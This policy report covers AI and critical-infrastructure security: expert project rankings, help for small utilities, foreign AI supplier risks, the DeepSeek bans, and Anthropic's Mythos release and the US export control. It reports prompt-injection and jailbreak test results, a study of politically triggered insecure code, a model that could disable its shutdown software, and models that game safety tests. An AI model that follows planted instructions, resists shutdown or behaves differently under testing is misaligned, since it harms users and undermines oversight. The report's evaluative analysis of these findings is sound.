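In a July 2026 study, Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank possible projects. The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance and a free, open hub of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness.

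The study covered 68 projects. The researchers first interviewed five of the 30 people they had invited. Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing public efforts on each one.

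The researchers converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Adding 1 counts the proposed project itself, on the assumption that every effort contributes equally.

The individual ratings aren't public, but the published averages and spreads are precise enough to reconstruct some of them. Participants could skip a project. If those who answered gave whole numbers, only one set of ratings fits each of these three results:

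| Project | Ratings that fit | Plain average | Converted importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | Four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.0 | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence with AI companies | Five 5s, six 4s, one 3 | 4.3 | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Open hub of security resources | One 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s, one 1 | 2.8 | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Deterrence ranked first because four of only nine people gave it a 5. By plain average, it ranks below intelligence sharing. If one of those four had given it a 4, deterrence's converted score would have dropped to 36.89, putting it seventh.

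The hub's result is even more fragile, because one person's rating of 5 supplied 100 of its 105 points. If that person had chosen 4, the hub would have fallen out of the ten most cost-effective projects. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the converted scale can give extreme ratings too much influence.

The contrast shows that an important project can still be a poor choice for the next person looking for something to work on. The formula's denominator is about 260 for deterrence and about 4 for the hub. A few motivated people could start the hub, whereas a deterrence strategy needs several government departments to agree. But only a government can credibly threaten sanctions, and the ranking doesn't show that a hub would prevent more harm than deterrence or that a government should build one instead.

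Some of the paper's authors also have commercial interests related to its recommendations. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the three authors who work there own shares in it. The second and third most cost-effective projects by raw score were protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for top-level security testing, both close to what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper also recommends work in that area. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. Neither the hub nor the deterrence strategy has an obvious link to either company's products.

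The experts' backgrounds may have influenced the results more. The organisers chose people with experience in AI, cybersecurity and national security, and focused on the most advanced AI systems. Hospital managers and water engineers might well have ranked backup staff or replacement equipment near the top.

### Who gets left behind

Both kinds of list tend to leave out small organisations. NIS2's size threshold spares a small charity the paperwork, but it also means that no NIS2 regulator checks whether the charity can protect its clients' records. Member states can choose whether to apply the directive to local government. In the United States, the law that requires water systems to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, covers only systems serving more than 3,300 people.

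Public help has also shrunk in the United States. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to another $707 million and 766 jobs, but the acting director told staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew who to give threat information to.

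It is hard to tell how much the cuts to CISA have reduced protection, and some experts had questioned the agency's effectiveness before them. But a town of 4,000 people usually can't hire a security company to replace a federal adviser, as a large bank can. If CISA also became the lead agency for AI, this ninth sector could take staff away from the eight it already manages.

Local governments lost another source of help when CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center in September 2025. The centre had given states, towns, schools and public hospitals free warnings and monitoring, but the nonprofit that runs it now charges for membership. A separate $1 billion federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity covered only the 2022 to 2025 budget years.

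Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gap:

- CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from a Washington think tank, asks Congress to fund security work by small businesses, volunteer-run software projects and infrastructure operators, including local utilities.
- Crichton and colleagues recommended in 2024 that operators help one another, for example by lending staff in an emergency or vetting products together.
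- OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations for keeping physical services running, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition's members include companies that sell industrial security, so they would gain from more spending, though the need for it is real.
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces the results, due on 9 December, of a 100-day project with operators of services that lives depend on.

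Paying for security products may not be enough. A free monitoring tool is of little use to a water utility whose only technician also repairs the pumps. Lending staff or paying for a monitoring service that several towns share would probably help more, because someone would respond to the alarms.

### The most strategic systems or the most exposed people?

The argument for protecting strategic systems first is that everyone depends on them. A well-defended clinic still can't run for long without electricity. State attackers also choose targets for their effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that in a war at sea, an enemy would go after the AI that supports ports, supply lines and troop movements. Skilled defenders are scarce, and spreading them across thousands of small utilities might leave no utility well protected. US policy leans toward putting strategic systems first.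 *Powering the Future* (Regan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the bulk-power system (roughly, the power stations and high-voltage network).

The argument for starting with the most exposed people is partly about fairness, since they have the least money and often can't use another service. It is also about where public money makes a difference. A large power company would probably have paid for much of its own protection, so a grant may only replace that spending, whereas a small utility might have done nothing without one.

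An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government has $10 million. It could spend it on a grid control centre that serves 4 million people and has a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that cuts the power for three days. Or it could give $50,000 to each of 200 water utilities that serve 5,000 people each and have a 4% yearly chance of a three-day failure. Either way, the money halves the risk. The expected saving each year is

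- grid: 4,000,000 people × 3 days × 0.25% = 30,000 person-days without service;
- water: 1,000,000 people × 3 days × 2% = 60,000 person-days without service.

The water utilities are the better choice. If the power cut lasted ten days, the grid's figure would rise to 100,000 and the grid would be the better choice. If the grid operator would have bought the same protection anyway, public money spent on it adds no protection. Governments rarely know how long the worst outage would last or what a company would have done without help, and companies asking for support have a reason to exaggerate both their importance and their need.

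The two groups also overlap. Montgomery (2026), a retired US admiral, told a House committee in April that Volt Typhoon had entered water utilities, among other systems, partly so it could disrupt military logistics. A port or an army base may buy its water from the nearest town, which makes a poorly funded utility a strategic target. The wind and solar farms attacked in Poland were also small sites.

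This makes a mixed approach more convincing than either ranking. Governments can require large operators and AI suppliers to pay for strong protection, and save public money for organisations that can't afford it. They can also get manufacturers to fix common weaknesses before sale. For example, a controller that won't run until someone changes its factory password is safer in both a village and a naval base. Andersen said CISA wanted to work with equipment makers so that operators wouldn't need expert knowledge of every product they use.

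Pendleton and colleagues give more weight to timing. Their December 2026 study recommends applying established technology resilience practices now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that changes become too expensive or impractical. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say that utilities have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. They think the money now going into AI can pay for resilience measures. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations.

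They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people who can step in when it fails. Waiting would hurt small operators most, because they can least afford to rebuild a system later. A city utility might keep a few engineers who can run the pumps by hand. In a small town, only one person may know how, and the town would need to record that knowledge and train a successor before that person retires.

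## Does it matter which country an AI supplier comes from?

A small utility or hospital usually can't build its own AI, so it depends on a supplier. Many cheap and capable models now come from China, and buyers don't always know when a product uses one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated three American companies that use Chinese models. One, Anysphere, had built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

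Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading library of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 modified versions, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026).

### Four separate risks

Public debate often treats "Chinese AI" or "the American cloud" as a single danger, but a foreign supplier can cause at least four different problems:

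- *Access to data.* The supplier's home government can order it to hand over what customers type and store.
- *Hidden or biased behaviour.* The model may act differently on certain topics or inputs, by design or by accident.
- *Weak security.* Outsiders may find the model easy to hijack, whatever its developer intended.
- *Withdrawal.* The supplier or its government may stop the service.

How much of each risk remains depends heavily on where the model runs. The hospital that wants a record summariser could either rent a foreign model over the internet or download a foreign open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

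| Risk | Rented from abroad | Downloaded and run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The supplier receives every record the model summarises | Mostly gone, if nothing on the hospital's computers sends data out |
| Hidden or biased behaviour | Remains | Remains, because it is in the weights |
| Weak security | Remains, though the supplier may add filters | Remains, and the hospital has to add its own filters |
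| Withdrawal | The summaries can stop at once | The copy keeps working, but updates may stop |

Although the weights can't send anything to China by themselves, the software that runs them can, and so can an AI agent with internet access. The hospital therefore still has to control outgoing connections. Even the House committees, which are very critical of Chinese AI, accepted that customers' data is much less likely to reach China when the models run on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

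The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that such dependence gives the Chinese government leverage even if it never uses it. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If Beijing did so, a hospital that had already downloaded a model would have time to find a replacement, though its copy would become outdated.

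Attackers also use Chinese models, which is a separate worry that often gets mixed in with these four. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government also rated the model as the most capable open-weight one for cyberattacks. This is a serious problem, but a hospital faces it whether or not it uses GLM-5.3, so choosing another supplier doesn't protect it.

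### Which governments can demand the data

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. These bodies must follow "strict approval procedures", but a company has no independent court in which to fight a demand. Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law reaches, since its wording is general and includes little about subsidiaries abroad. This disagreement hardly matters for a hospital that rents a model hosted in China, because the data it sends to the model is already in the country.

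American law also reaches data held abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages or files, and the provider can challenge the demand. The act has its own procedure for demands that conflict with foreign law, but it covers only countries that have a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, but the EU doesn't.

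The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. Congress passed a separate provision for intelligence gathering, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in 2008 and has to renew it every few years. Section 702 lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. A French patient is therefore much better protected against an American prosecutor than against an American intelligence agency.

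The main legal difference between the United States and China is whether companies can refuse a government demand for data. American companies have challenged their government in court over data and sometimes won, which is hard to imagine in China. But citizens of other countries still face some risk from American suppliers. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened so far.

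A supplier may also face demands that it can't legally meet. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI, and that a company can manage some of the conflicts but not resolve them. For example, China's data law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval, even if the court orders it.

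Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A hospital can store encrypted files with a foreign cloud company and keep the only key, but an ordinary language model needs the unencrypted text of a record to summarise it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which makes the data harder for the cloud company to read. The hospital then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

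### Does political wording make DeepSeek's code less secure?

Hidden behaviour is difficult to test for because it may appear only when a prompt contains certain words. The best-known attempt is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company downloaded the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and ran them without the filters in DeepSeek's own app, so its results apply to local hosting.

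The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks. They added details unrelated to the task to the standing instructions, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", in 121 combinations. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model rated the security of each answer. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and the rating model's accuracy at spotting vulnerable code was 91%.

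CrowdStrike found that 27.2% of DeepSeek's code was vulnerable when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% without such details. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

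The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers were independent and the normal rate also came from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038.

The increase is then about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing in a single comparison, but among 120 comparisons luck alone should produce one or two increases of that size. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed an even stronger effect.

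CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow these rules might have taught it to associate politically sensitive words with something bad. It might then perform worse whenever those words appear, even on non-political tasks. Researchers have seen similar side effects of narrow training in other models and call them *emergent misalignment*.

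A simpler explanation is that unusual details distract the model. CrowdStrike's list had no equally unusual but politically harmless place, such as Bhutan. Including one would have helped rule out this explanation. The company also sells security products, so it benefits from worry about insecure code. But anyone can download the same weights and run a similar test.

The problem may not be specific to China. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek's bias with that of Grok, an American model from Elon Musk's xAI.

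Most hospitals and water utilities will never mention Falun Gong to their AI system, but a clinic for Uyghur refugees might mention Uyghurs every day, so it would need to test the model with the words its patients use. Results can also depend on the language of the test. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. An immigration office that tested such a model in English could miss most of the bias its Chinese-speaking clients would meet.

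None of this is evidence of a deliberate backdoor, though tests can't rule one out.

### How easy are Chinese models to hijack?

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST describes the evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

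The most important result for public services concerned agent hijacking, CAISI's name for prompt injection against AI agents. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole logins.

CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model drops its usual refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result matters more to a hospital, because its staff have little reason to ask for malware, while letters and referrals from strangers end up in patients' records.

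Local hosting doesn't fix these weaknesses. CAISI had run the DeepSeek weights on its own computers, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released it in June, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the best one for each of four malicious tasks and three routes into the model (emails, calendar entries and documents). None of them succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test covered only one malicious task and one route.

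A clean result on a fixed test of known attacks doesn't prove much. The next version, GLM-5.3, was one of the models that Google DeepMind's attacking agents defeated in all but one scenario.

These comparisons also mix up nationality with openness. In the July security tests, the closed American models had their suppliers' usual extra safeguards, while the open-weight Chinese models had none, just as they would have none if a hospital hosted them itself. This is a fair comparison of what a buyer gets, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse at security, because an American open-weight model would also arrive without those safeguards.

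CAISI isn't a neutral evaluator. Part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used its 2025 results to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that don't support that message. Although it found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The good hijacking result for GLM-5.2 doesn't support Lutnick's message either.

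Chinese evaluators have also found problems. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports on an October study by a Chinese AI safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

All these tests may be getting less reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use, and Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models.

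The evidence suggests that the older DeepSeek models were a poor choice for reading strangers' documents, and that open-weight models in general need more protection. A buyer learns more from tests of a model than from its country of origin.

### What the DeepSeek bans cover

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its becoming popular in January 2025. Most of the measures cover the company's app and online services, which store users' data in China.

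| Government | Date | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Use by government bodies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app |
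| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Use in public administration |

Texas and several other American states also barred the app from government devices.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent, and let downloads resume after DeepSeek changed its practices. The regulator was protecting users, and it identified a fault that DeepSeek could correct. The bans on using DeepSeek on government devices mainly protect the state, and an Australian patient could still type symptoms into the app at home.

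The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning, which preceded the country's ban, exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them locally without any contact with the company's servers. The exemption fits the agency's main concern, the danger to data, because local hosting removes most of that danger.

The House committees propose going further by keeping Chinese-developed models, including downloaded ones, out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Bot Mutiny describes a narrow waiver process for federal use. Fear of Chinese data law can't justify banning downloaded models that run on American computers, so the case for a ban has to rest on hidden behaviour, weak security or dependence, for which the evidence is more mixed.

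The committees' strongest argument is that an early ban costs buyers less than a late one. A House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. If DoorDash's experience is typical, though, a copied model is easier to replace than equipment on a thousand towers.

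### China's limits on foreign technology

China also restricts foreign suppliers. In May 2023, after a security review, its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Government purchasing guidelines from December 2023 favour approved Chinese processors and operating systems over Intel and AMD chips and Microsoft Windows. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones already installed.

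Neither these limits on American chips nor a ban on DeepSeek's models proves that the products contain anything harmful. Both governments also want to help their own companies, and security rules are a convenient way to do it. But despite their very different political systems, they seem to agree that a rival shouldn't be able to switch off or look inside their most sensitive systems.

### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

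European governments mostly worry about a friendlier country, the United States. Much of Europe's public sector runs on American software and clouds, which limits its *digital sovereignty*, a state's ability to run essential digital services without depending on a foreign government's consent. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court itself. The worry grew in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its most advanced models for all users.

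That month France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, said it would replace the data analysis software of the American company Palantir with a product from the French firm ChapsVision. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also moved away from Palantir, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The DGSI first turned to Palantir after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. It renewed its contract for three years in December 2025, so even an agency with a strong reason to leave a supplier may need years to do so.

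Switching to a French supplier reduces two risks for the DGSI, because the US government can no longer cut off the software or use American law to demand data from the supplier. The switch does little about weak security, which depends on the quality of ChapsVision's product. This kind of sovereignty protects the French state and only indirectly its citizens, and it makes no obvious difference to the people in the agency's files, who are under the same surveillance as before.

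The European Commission's 2026 Tech Sovereignty Package is meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology more widely. The German Marshall Fund says that the package, together with the EU's next long-term budget, puts more money into European technology. The Commission had planned the package around two laws, one on cloud and AI computing and one on chips. It had earlier aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

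More capacity helps only if European companies control it. An American company can build a data centre in Frankfurt and still have to comply with a US warrant under the CLOUD Act. A European company's data centre will probably run on American-designed chips, so the US government could restrict new deliveries but couldn't easily switch off chips already installed.

According to the same commentary, full sovereignty is neither achievable nor a practical goal, and Europe will probably move national security data onto its own systems first while businesses continue to use American technology. The German Marshall Fund promotes cooperation between Europe and the United States, so it has a reason to favour this compromise, but it makes sense for a state to start with national security data. Hospitals and benefits offices would probably come later, even though their patients and clients also have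 no alternative service.

### Keeping data at home or spreading it abroad

Some governments respond to dependence on foreign suppliers with *localisation*, a requirement to keep data inside the country. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres exposed a weakness in keeping data in one country. RUSI argues that large cloud companies can offer resilience that data centres in a single country can't.

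Its main example is Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services while Russia was bombing it. Ukrainian law had required much government data to stay in the country. Parliament changed this in February 2022, about a week before the full-scale invasion, and ministries then copied their data to clouds elsewhere in Europe. A missile strike on a data centre in Ukraine would therefore no longer destroy the only copy of the land register or the tax records.

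RUSI also points to Estonia's "data embassy", a set of servers in Luxembourg that hold copies of important state databases. A treaty gives the site protections similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. This lets Estonia store the copies away from a possible Russian attack while keeping legal control of the data.

Localisation laws tend to treat where data is stored and who runs the data centre as one question. The location determines whether a missile or a flood can destroy the data, while the company running the centre determines which governments can demand the data or order the service to stop. Estonia moved its data abroad but kept it under Estonian jurisdiction. A European hospital that uses a nearby data centre run by an American company keeps its data local but exposes it to American jurisdiction.

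Dispersal also has problems. As RUSI notes, Iran named American technology companies as targets, so relying on them for safety may expose a country to a war between others. Ukraine also had friendly neighbours willing to host its data, which might otherwise have been destroyed or captured. A country that faces little risk of invasion may reasonably worry more about foreign legal demands.

A copy of patients' records in Luxembourg is useful only if somebody can read it, and the AI summariser also needs a running model, suitable chips and a working connection. If an attack cuts the country's internet cables, a hospital cannot reach a model hosted abroad. It therefore needs something that works inside the building as well as a distant copy of its data.

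### Comparing the options

| Option | Risk it removes or reduces | What it leaves | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a foreign online service | Access to data and withdrawal by that supplier's government | The same risks from permitted foreign suppliers | Fewer or more expensive tools; some staff will use banned ones anyway |
| Ban on a country's models, even when run locally | Hidden behaviour and weak security in those models | Similar faults in the models that replace them | Loss of some of the best models for private use |
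| Local hosting | Most access to data, and sudden withdrawal | Hidden behaviour and weak security | Computers, skilled staff and protective filters |
| Several suppliers | Withdrawal | The other three, with more companies holding data | Paying for and testing more than one system |
| Independent testing | Some hidden behaviour and weak security | Access to data and withdrawal | Some delay, and fees unless a public body pays |

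The bans on DeepSeek's app are the easiest to defend. The risk to data is clear, and a public office loses little because it can use other services.

A ban on downloaded Chinese models could make patients' data less private. The House report says that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If a European hospital can't use the Chinese models on its own computers, it may rent a better American model instead, and its records will go to a company subject to the CLOUD Act. It could also choose a European open-weight model, perhaps from France's Mistral, if the model works well enough for summaries.

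The case for banning models by country is stronger where a mistake could cut off power or water and the operator can't check the model's advice independently. Even there, requiring every model to pass the same tests and work within the same fixed limits would also catch a badly secured American product. But a ban is much easier to enforce, provided the operator knows which models it is running. The House committees' proposed "AI bill of materials" would help by making suppliers disclose which models are in a product.

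Using several AI suppliers protects against a government-ordered cutoff only if no single government can stop all of them. A hospital with contracts with two American companies is safer if one has a software bug or goes bankrupt, but a single order from the US government could still affect both. To protect against such an order, the hospital needs a backup that is either from a supplier under a different government or already installed on its own computers.

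Independent testing is the cheapest option for a small organisation if someone else does it. CrowdStrike advises every organisation to test a model in the setting where it will work, which is practical for a bank but not for a clinic with one IT technician. A public testing centre could try each popular model on typical hospital tasks and publish the results. Those results would be more credible if the centre tested domestic models in the same way and wasn't also responsible for promoting national industry.

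For the record summariser, the hospital might reasonably rent a strong model from a supplier whose legal obligations it can accept, and keep a smaller downloaded model ready on a local server. The smaller model could come from any country if it passes the tests and has no internet access. Its summaries would be worse, but doctors would still have them if the rented model became unavailable.

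## Who may use the strongest AI for defence, and who can cut it off?

A downloaded model on a local server can keep producing the hospital's summaries, but it probably can't match the strongest models at finding flaws in software. A few American companies own most of the strongest models. In June 2026 the US government ordered one of these companies, Anthropic, to stop serving foreigners, and customers everywhere lost access to its two newest models for two weeks.

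### Why the same skill helps attackers and defenders

To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code, picks out a place where unexpected input might make the program misbehave, and writes a test to see whether it does. A defender uses the result to write a *patch*, a correction to the program, while an attacker turns the test into an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to break in. The first steps are the same for both, and the program's code doesn't reveal which of them is using the model.

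Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found such a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looks genuine to customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, used the flaw as an example because wolfSSL already had a patch.

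Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the decision in a blog post on the day of the announcement, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

As an invented example, suppose the head start lasts 180 days. The company that makes a hospital's records software gets the model on day 0, finds a serious flaw on day 20 and releases a patch on day 34. The hospital installs the patch on day 60, so attackers who get a similar model on day 180 can't use that flaw. The hospital's booking system comes from a small local firm that also has to wait until day 180 for the model. If the firm and the attackers both find a flaw in it on day 200 and the hospital installs the patch on day 240,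 the booking system is exposed for 40 days.

If everyone had received the model on day 0, both systems would have been exposed for 40 days. Limited release therefore helps the records system and leaves the booking system no worse off, unless attackers steal the model early or build their own sooner than expected.

### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners in April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on one town's water utility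 would affect far fewer, but an attack on the company that writes the utility's software might affect close to that many.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most partners' findings are still secret because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so outsiders can't check the total.

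VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public records early in the programme. It found 75 that mentioned Anthropic and 40 that credited its researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. This count probably understated the programme's results, because public records appear well after flaws are discovered, but it was still a good reason not to accept the larger numbers without checking them.

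The evidence is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to *maintainers*, the people who look after each project, and they had patched 75. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a running count that covers flaws of every severity and several Claude models.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
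| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 skipped the outside review |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, the number of known patches rose by at most 629 − 75 = 554. At that pace, clearing the remaining reports would take

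(5,087 − 629) ÷ (554 ÷ 164) ≈ 1,320 days,

or about three and a half years. The real delay may be shorter, since some reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a patch also does nothing for a hospital until somebody installs it.

Anthropic agrees that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Giving the model to another hundred people looking for flaws would mostly add to these projects' backlogs. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably help the public more, at least for a while.

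### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

That Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposing an *export control*, a legal limit on giving goods, software or services to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't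 explain why the restriction was needed.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown that evening.

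Access to the two models returned at different times:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to selected partners | Anthropic releases it to the public |
| 12 June | The US requires a licence for foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts it down for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | The US drops the requirement for approved US organisations | Still shut down |
| 30 June | The US lifts the export control | The US lifts the export control |
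| 1 July | Available to approved US organisations | Available again worldwide |

The German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter allowing it, dated 26 June. The approved list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter ended the licence requirement for both models. But partners outside the United States did not get Mythos 5 back at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend access to them.

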